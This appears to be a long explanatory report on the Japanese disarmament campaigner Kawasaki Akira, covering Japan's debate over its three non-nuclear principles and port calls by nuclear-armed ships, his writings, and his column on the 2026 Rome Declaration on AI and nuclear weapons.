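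Japanese governments have always counted a visit by a nuclear-armed ship as bringing nuclear weapons into the country, which the third principle forbids, but the United States has not. *非核三原則について* (2022) ("On the three non-nuclear principles"), a briefing paper on the website of the former foreign minister Okada Katsuya, traces the disagreement to 1960, when the two countries revised their security treaty and agreed to consult before any major change in the equipment of American forces in Japan. An official inquiry in 2010 confirmed that a record of the talks interpreted such a change as the "introduction" of nuclear weapons and left the existing procedures for the "entry" of ships and aircraft unchanged. On the American reading, a ship could therefore dock with nuclear weapons aboard without consultation.

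Japan's official position used to be that it would refuse any request to bring in nuclear weapons, and that since no request had ever been made, no weapons had entered. Okada changed this in March 2010, when he told a parliamentary committee that in an emergency, Japan might not be able to stay safe without allowing a nuclear-armed ship to make a temporary port call. In that case, he said, the government of the day would stake its own fate on the decision and explain it to the public.

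Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, has repeatedly said that she follows Okada's answer. In November 2025 she would not commit to keeping a statement in Japan's National Security Strategy that the principles will remain unshaken. At the ceremonies in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 2026, she said that Japan was upholding the principles. Kawasaki noticed that she did not say it would continue to uphold them. On 14 October she told a lower-house committee that there was room to consider how to word the policy.

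The dispute arose because by the end of 2026 Japan is due to revise the three documents that set out its security strategy, defence plans and military purchases. In June the two ruling parties published proposals for the revision. The Liberal Democratic Party did not mention the principles, while its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wanted a "realistic" examination of the third one. Takaichi has ruled out both Japanese nuclear weapons and an arrangement to share American ones, so Kawasaki thinks the dispute is only about whether Japan will let American ships carrying nuclear weapons enter its ports.

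By early November, Japanese media were reporting that the government might write an exception into the third principle. Kawasaki called this a loophole and objected first to the timetable. The government's expert panel reportedly would not publish its advice until a tax cut had passed in early December. Parliament was to close on 12 December, and the cabinet was to decide by the end of the year. That left parliament almost no time to debate a policy it had affirmed unanimously, and Kawasaki thought this showed contempt for the legislature. His complaint seems fair even if one favours the exception.

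Kawasaki argued in the Chugoku Shimbun that Japan's three non-nuclear principles grew out of the country's reflection on the sacrifices of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Okinawa, according to APLN's English summary, *National policy*. He wants Japan to join the ban treaty, which he says would amount to making the principles law.

That comparison probably understates the change he is asking for. Japan has kept both the three principles and the nuclear umbrella for more than fifty years, and a law on the principles alone could leave the umbrella in place. The ban treaty also forbids members to encourage another state to possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, and it is hard to see how a member could keep asking the United States to do so on its behalf. The one point really in dispute is port calls. The treaty has no explicit rule about ships in transit, so Kawasaki has to rely on its ban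 on assistance, and he words that part of his argument more cautiously than the rest.

### The case for deterrence

The government believes the umbrella keeps Japan safe among three nuclear-armed neighbours. Its National Security Strategy of December 2022 calls China the greatest strategic challenge Japan has faced, North Korea a graver and more imminent threat than ever before, and Russia, since its invasion of Ukraine, a strong security concern. Takaichi has written that the third principle would be "a hindrance" in an emergency.

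Takamine Yasunobu of the Okazaki Institute, a foreign policy research organisation, set out the reasoning in *歓迎すべき岡田外相の非核三原則に関する新発言* (2010), a comment published the day after Okada's answer. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. He argued that insisting on a strict reading of the third principle would conflict with this practice, constrain later governments and weaken the deterrent that protects Japan. Takamine had expected the worst from Okada, who favoured a nuclear-free zone in East Asia and moving half a step out from under the nuclear umbrella. He was relieved that even Okada would not rule out exceptions.

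North Korea has supplied the most concrete argument for changing the three non-nuclear principles. In September 2017, after it had tested a nuclear device for the sixth time and fired missiles over Japan, the defence newspaper *Wing* (2017) called for a review of the principles. It quoted Ishiba Shigeru, a senior Liberal Democrat who later became prime minister, asking whether it was right for Japan to seek the protection of the nuclear umbrella while refusing to have the weapons on its soil. He complained that Japan had in effect added a fourth principle, not to discuss the matter. The government immediately said that it would keep the existing three.

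Ishiba had found a real inconsistency between Japan's non-nuclear principles and its reliance on the US nuclear umbrella. He was inclined to resolve it by loosening the principles, whereas Kawasaki would have Japan give up the umbrella.

Not all supporters of deterrence think the practical case for bringing nuclear weapons into Japan is complete. When Ishiba became prime minister in 2024, Fukuda Junichi of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation listed the points that any proposal would have to settle, in *「核共有及び核持ち込み」の議論で押さえておくべきポイント* (2024) ("Points to grasp in the debate on nuclear sharing and the admission of nuclear weapons"). They included what the terms meant and why Japan needed such arrangements at all. Fukuda treated them as a matter for the medium or long term, which is hard to reconcile with a decision by the end of the year.

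This debate rests partly on a disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, which the evidence may never settle. Yoshida Fumihiko of Nagasaki University contrasts two historians' views in *核兵器問題の主な論点整理* ("The main points at issue on nuclear weapons"). Lawrence Freedman, who studies nuclear strategy, thinks the long peace in Europe after 1945 suggests that deterrence works, because nobody could be confident of controlling a nuclear war and the fear of one made leaders careful. Francis Gavin replies that scholars still argue about what caused the First World War, and that explaining why a war did not happen is harder still. If Gavin is right, the government cannot show that the nuclear umbrella has protected Japan, and Kawasaki, who is proposing the change, cannot show that Japan would have been as safe without it.

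### Security without weapons

Kawasaki's alternative is what the council calls security without weapons. He concedes that many people will see it as mere idealism. In a September 2026 column, he acknowledged that a balance of military power can bring peace for a while, but he thinks such a peace cannot last and always carries the risk of war. He also argued that a country's dependence on its military harms human rights, democracy and the environment at home.

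The reasoning starts from the arms race, in which one side arms because it feels threatened, the other feels threatened and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. 平和構想研究会's *「武器によらない安全保障」とは何か* (2026) ("What is security without weapons?"), the notice for the council's September meeting, presents "common security" as the way out. Under this approach, rivals recognise each other's need to be safe and pursue it through dialogue and diplomacy. A collection of essays that Kawasaki and Aoi published in 2024 connects the idea to Japan's constitution. It discusses whether Japan's military build-up is worsening the security environment that the government cites to justify it, and whether the constitution was meant to stop governments from preparing for war.

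*平和のための軍事力を考える* (2015) ("Thinking about military power for peace"), an essay by Hosoya Yuichi in the journal Gaiko, questions whether getting rid of arms would actually bring peace. Hosoya is a Keio University professor who advised Japan's National Security Secretariat, and the Foreign Ministry carries the essay on its website. The spiral that Kawasaki describes can happen when both sides are mainly afraid. If one of them wants territory, restraint by the other may only make an attack easier. Common security also depends on other countries cooperating, and Japan would need three of them to do so.

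Kawasaki has applied the idea to particular parts of the security revision, including higher military spending. He argued against the increase by citing a 2025 paper by Nan Tian and Xiao Liang of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They put world military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion and argued that it can divert money from social programmes, slow growth and widen inequality. The paper supports his claim that spending on arms harms society, but it does not address whether arms prevent an attack, which is the benefit the government is paying for.

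He also opposes nuclear-powered submarines, which the Japan Innovation Party wants Japan to acquire. The Liberal Democrats ask more vaguely for a prompt look at "next-generation" propulsion. All six countries that operate nuclear-powered submarines have nuclear weapons, although the reactor itself is not a weapon. Kawasaki thinks that acquiring the submarines would overturn Japan's basic policy on both defence and atomic energy. In October he warned readers about a government advertising campaign on security, planned for television, YouTube, Instagram and the Tokyo underground. He thought it was meant to win consent for a larger defence budget before the documents came out, and urged people not to accept the advertisements uncritically.

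The council said it would publish its own concrete proposals before the end of 2026. A reader commented on the notice for its September meeting to ask what would become of Japan's security, now that drones and cyberattacks have changed warfare and China, North Korea and Russia pose a threat. The reader wanted to hear from experts.

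## What has he published, and what does he say about artificial intelligence?

Kawasaki makes many of these arguments in short pieces for general readers, published in a monthly column, a blog and, since September 2026, a newsletter. He has also written books. His main statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons is a column of a few paragraphs about a conference of Nobel laureates.

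### Books, chapters and lectures

Kawasaki has written books on nuclear proliferation and on banning nuclear weapons, published by the Tokyo publisher Iwanami Shoten. He also wrote a book for young readers, "My job is to make the world peaceful", which has the same title as his 2023 lecture.

Kawasaki argued for a ban on nuclear weapons before one existed, in a booklet chapter that Hiroshima City University keeps online. Its title translates as "From the inhumanity of nuclear weapons to a ban treaty". The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had deadlocked in May 2015 after the United States and others blocked agreement over the Middle East, and newspapers reported that a world without nuclear weapons was receding. Kawasaki thought this coverage missed what delegates had spent four weeks discussing, the human harm the weapons do and whether to outlaw them. By the end, 107 countries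 had endorsed Austria's pledge to work towards a ban.

He was right about where the diplomacy was heading, though the headlines had a point too, since the ban came without the nuclear-armed states.

Kawasaki made a similar case in English in the Palestine-Israel Journal, which described him as ICAN's co-chair. He argued that attention to the human and environmental effects of weapons of mass destruction could bring about "a paradigm shift" if civil society took an active part.

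In his lectures he spends more time on what ordinary people can do. He spoke about this in 2019 at a citizens' peace gathering in Takarazuka, a city near Osaka, and the city printed the talk in *いま、語りつぐ 平和への願い XVI* (2021). In the 2023 lecture, Kawasaki described a nuclear famine in which soot and dust from the explosions would cloud the whole atmosphere, harvests would collapse for years, and people would starve far from any target. He said everyone would lose from the moment anyone used the weapons. He also pointed to cities in nuclear-armed countries, including New York and Washington, that had backed ICAN's appeal, and to members of parliament who were organising across borders.

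### The column, the blog and the newsletter

The monthly column in Nihon Hidankyo's newspaper has a title that means roughly "Dispatches at sea from a non-nuclear sailor". Many of its readers presumably know the subject well, and some lived through the bombings. Each column is only a few paragraphs long, so he usually covers one development, gives the facts and ends with what he thinks should happen next.

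In July 2026 he wrote a column about the cost of nuclear weapons, which its title gives as 600,000 yen a second. That is about 19 trillion yen a year. In August he wrote about the proposal for Japanese nuclear-powered submarines.

The October column was about nuclear testing. A year earlier, President Trump had announced that he had ordered tests to resume. His energy secretary ruled out nuclear explosions, but when a television interviewer asked Trump whether he meant explosive tests, he replied that other countries were doing it and the United States would too. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that monitors the global test ban had recorded very small seismic events at the time but had difficulty establishing their cause. According to Kawasaki, the dispute continued at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's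 review conference that spring. The conference president proposed a text asking states not to carry out even low-yield tests, but the conference did not adopt it. President Putin has said that Russia will test if the United States does.

Kawasaki proposed strengthening the norm against nuclear testing at the United Nations General Assembly and continuing to publicise what tests do to people and the environment. Campaigners used the same method to win the ban treaty. It may work less well against very small tests, because it is hard to shame a government for an explosion that monitors cannot confirm.

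He also posts the columns online. His blog, which he calls his "blog and notes", is partly an archive, with explanations of the ban treaty, a section of English articles, and lists of his press coverage since 2017. When he announced the newsletter there, Kawasaki said that international society looks quite different to people doing peace work than it does in university lectures on international relations or on Japanese television news. He wanted to describe that view for readers who are anxious about war and nuclear weapons, and to help them think about what they could do.

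The first issue, on 15 September 2026, was about the ban treaty's review conference. By the start of December, more than twenty posts had followed, ranging from event listings to a quick response to Prime Minister Takaichi's speech at the United Nations. In that response, Kawasaki looked for points to welcome as well as points that worried him. Anyone can read some of the posts, but reading others in full requires free registration with just an email address.

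### The Rome conference and his column on AI

In *AIと核兵器* ("AI and nuclear weapons"), written for the September 2026 issue, Kawasaki reported that Nobel laureates had held an international conference on AI and nuclear war in Rome in July. He wrote that the participants included ICAN, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to work on disarmament.

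IPPNW and a standing assembly of laureates against nuclear war initiated the meeting, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The Vatican hosted the first two days, 14 and 15 July, at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence outside Rome. Participants signed a declaration on the Capitoline Hill in Rome on 16 July, the anniversary of the first nuclear test, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) lists among the signers the peace laureates Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor.

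Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people attended, including experts from Google DeepMind and the two companies Kawasaki named. Some of the companies' staff joined the discussions on nuclear weapons. A photograph in Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) shows Jason Pruet of OpenAI on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, beside Suzuki Tatsujiro of Nagasaki University. However, sending experts to a conference does not commit a company to a declaration, and Kawasaki wrote only that the companies took part.

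*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, warns that a dangerous AI race is beginning while the nuclear arms race gets worse. Kawasaki quoted this warning and then summarised the declaration's six points.

| Kawasaki's summary | Main content of the declaration |
|---|---|
| Prevent an arms race in both AI and nuclear weapons | Share the benefits of AI, promote uses that serve human wellbeing, and hold back the most destabilising ones |
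| "Responsible development": AI that accords with humanity's interests, such as international law and human rights | The same aim; developers also publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability for whether the models follow them; no fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it |
| "Responsible use": no irresponsible use of AI in nuclear weapon systems | A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch; no automated system makes the final decision to launch; nuclear-armed states check their forces for weaknesses |
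| "Responsible governance": governments, companies and international organisations slow AI development down, verify it and evaluate it | Shared systems of verification and evaluation that would make a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI possible; support for the United Nations scientific panel on AI |
| "Responsible leadership" that controls nuclear weapons and AI | Mainly education, mentoring and a voice for young people; also a shared store of data on threats to humanity |
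| Abolition of nuclear weapons | Negotiations to eliminate them within an agreed time; also lower alert levels, more time for decisions, and less reliance on launching at the first warning of attack |

His summary is fair for its length. It differs most from the original on leadership, where the laureates wrote mostly about preparing the next generation and he wrote about keeping the technologies under control. He also made the demand on governance a little more direct, since the participants wanted governments and companies to build the means for a coordinated slowdown.

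The demand he left out altogether concerns AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. It is the one that most directly affects the companies he had just named. According to Clarke, two weeks after the conference more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a separate statement that they might be close to automating AI research. Kawasaki was writing for a newspaper about the atomic bomb, which is probably why he kept to the parts most closely related to nuclear weapons.

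The participants wanted the proposed treaty to prohibit "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear systems, and Kawasaki wrote of "irresponsible" use, but neither word specifies which uses a government would have to give up. For example, a computer that sorts satellite images for signs of a missile launch doesn't decide to fire anything, but it could mislead the person who does. The organisers knew about this problem, and Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes how to define meaningful human control as a recurrent theme of the discussions.

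Kawasaki closed by saying he hoped that control of AI and nuclear weapons, as a problem all countries share, could give them a way to start a dialogue as international society becomes more divided and confused.

Such talks could start with rivals confirming a limit they already accept, since no government advocates letting AI take charge of nuclear launch decisions. This promise would require them to give up little, so it would be a good opening for talks but a poor measure of progress. The laureates gave a reason for doubt in their preamble, noting that a few countries and corporations control the most advanced AI, which leaves limited incentives for cooperation. They also expected AI to sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states.

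The ban treaty's members addressed the same danger in their declaration that December. But none of them had nuclear weapons, and the dialogue Kawasaki hopes for must include governments that have them. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, called the Rome Declaration a useful starting point but thought its practical value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

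### Weapons that run out of control

Kawasaki had touched on AI once before, in the 2023 lecture, while explaining the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself, and it then stood at 90 seconds to midnight. Kawasaki described some of the dangers behind that setting, including Russia's nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine and faults in equipment connected with nuclear weapons. He then asked what would happen if the artificial intelligence in charge of various weapons went out of control. The printed summary of the lecture does not include an answer.

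The question covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is too brief to count as a position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. He does not discuss them in his account of the Rome Declaration either. Pugwash reports that speakers at the conference discussed them, and CADE described the declaration as a call for cooperation on them. The adopted text contains no specific demand about autonomous weapons outside nuclear systems.

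### ICAN's argument about deterrence

ICAN drew a more radical conclusion about AI than Kawasaki did in his column. Its article *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026), published on the day the conference opened, argues that AI exposes a flaw that nuclear deterrence has always had. Kawasaki did not repeat this argument in his summary of the Rome Declaration.

It starts from the premise that deterrence works through fear, so a threat has to act on a human mind. A display of force cannot frighten an algorithm, although someone can feed it false data. ICAN argued that the psychological basis of deterrence weakens as AI takes over more of the interpretation of a crisis.

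ICAN acknowledged that current systems assist commanders rather than replace them. But the software affects which information commanders see, in what order, and how quickly they feel they must respond. It can also make mistakes or be hacked. A commander who trusts the software may act faster than one relying on personal judgement. When several nuclear-armed states use such systems, the systems may react to one another in ways nobody predicted.

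This second part of the argument is stronger, because bad information and too little time are dangerous even when a human has the final word. The point about fear matters most if machines make the decisions, and ICAN accepts that no government is proposing that. As long as leaders decide, a threat can still frighten them. Deterrence also may not need fear at all. A system might hold back from an attack if its designers had built it to take the likely consequences into account.

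From this ICAN concluded that human control over launches is important but cannot make nuclear weapons safe, since near-disasters happened long before AI. It wants governments to be open about how they use AI in nuclear systems and wants talks at the United Nations to continue, but it does not want anyone to make deterrence "AI-proof". It believes the only reliable remedy is to eliminate the weapons. Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, made the same argument at the conference. In an interview reported in *Nuclear weapons and AI demand a new way of thinking*, published by the Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW), she pointed out that the word "deterrence" has "terror" at its root.

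The Rome Declaration was more of a compromise. Its participants also wanted abolition, but they asked nuclear-armed states to "strengthen strategic stability", meaning to make a crisis less likely to end in nuclear war while the weapons still exist. ICAN had called strategic stability a myth two days earlier.
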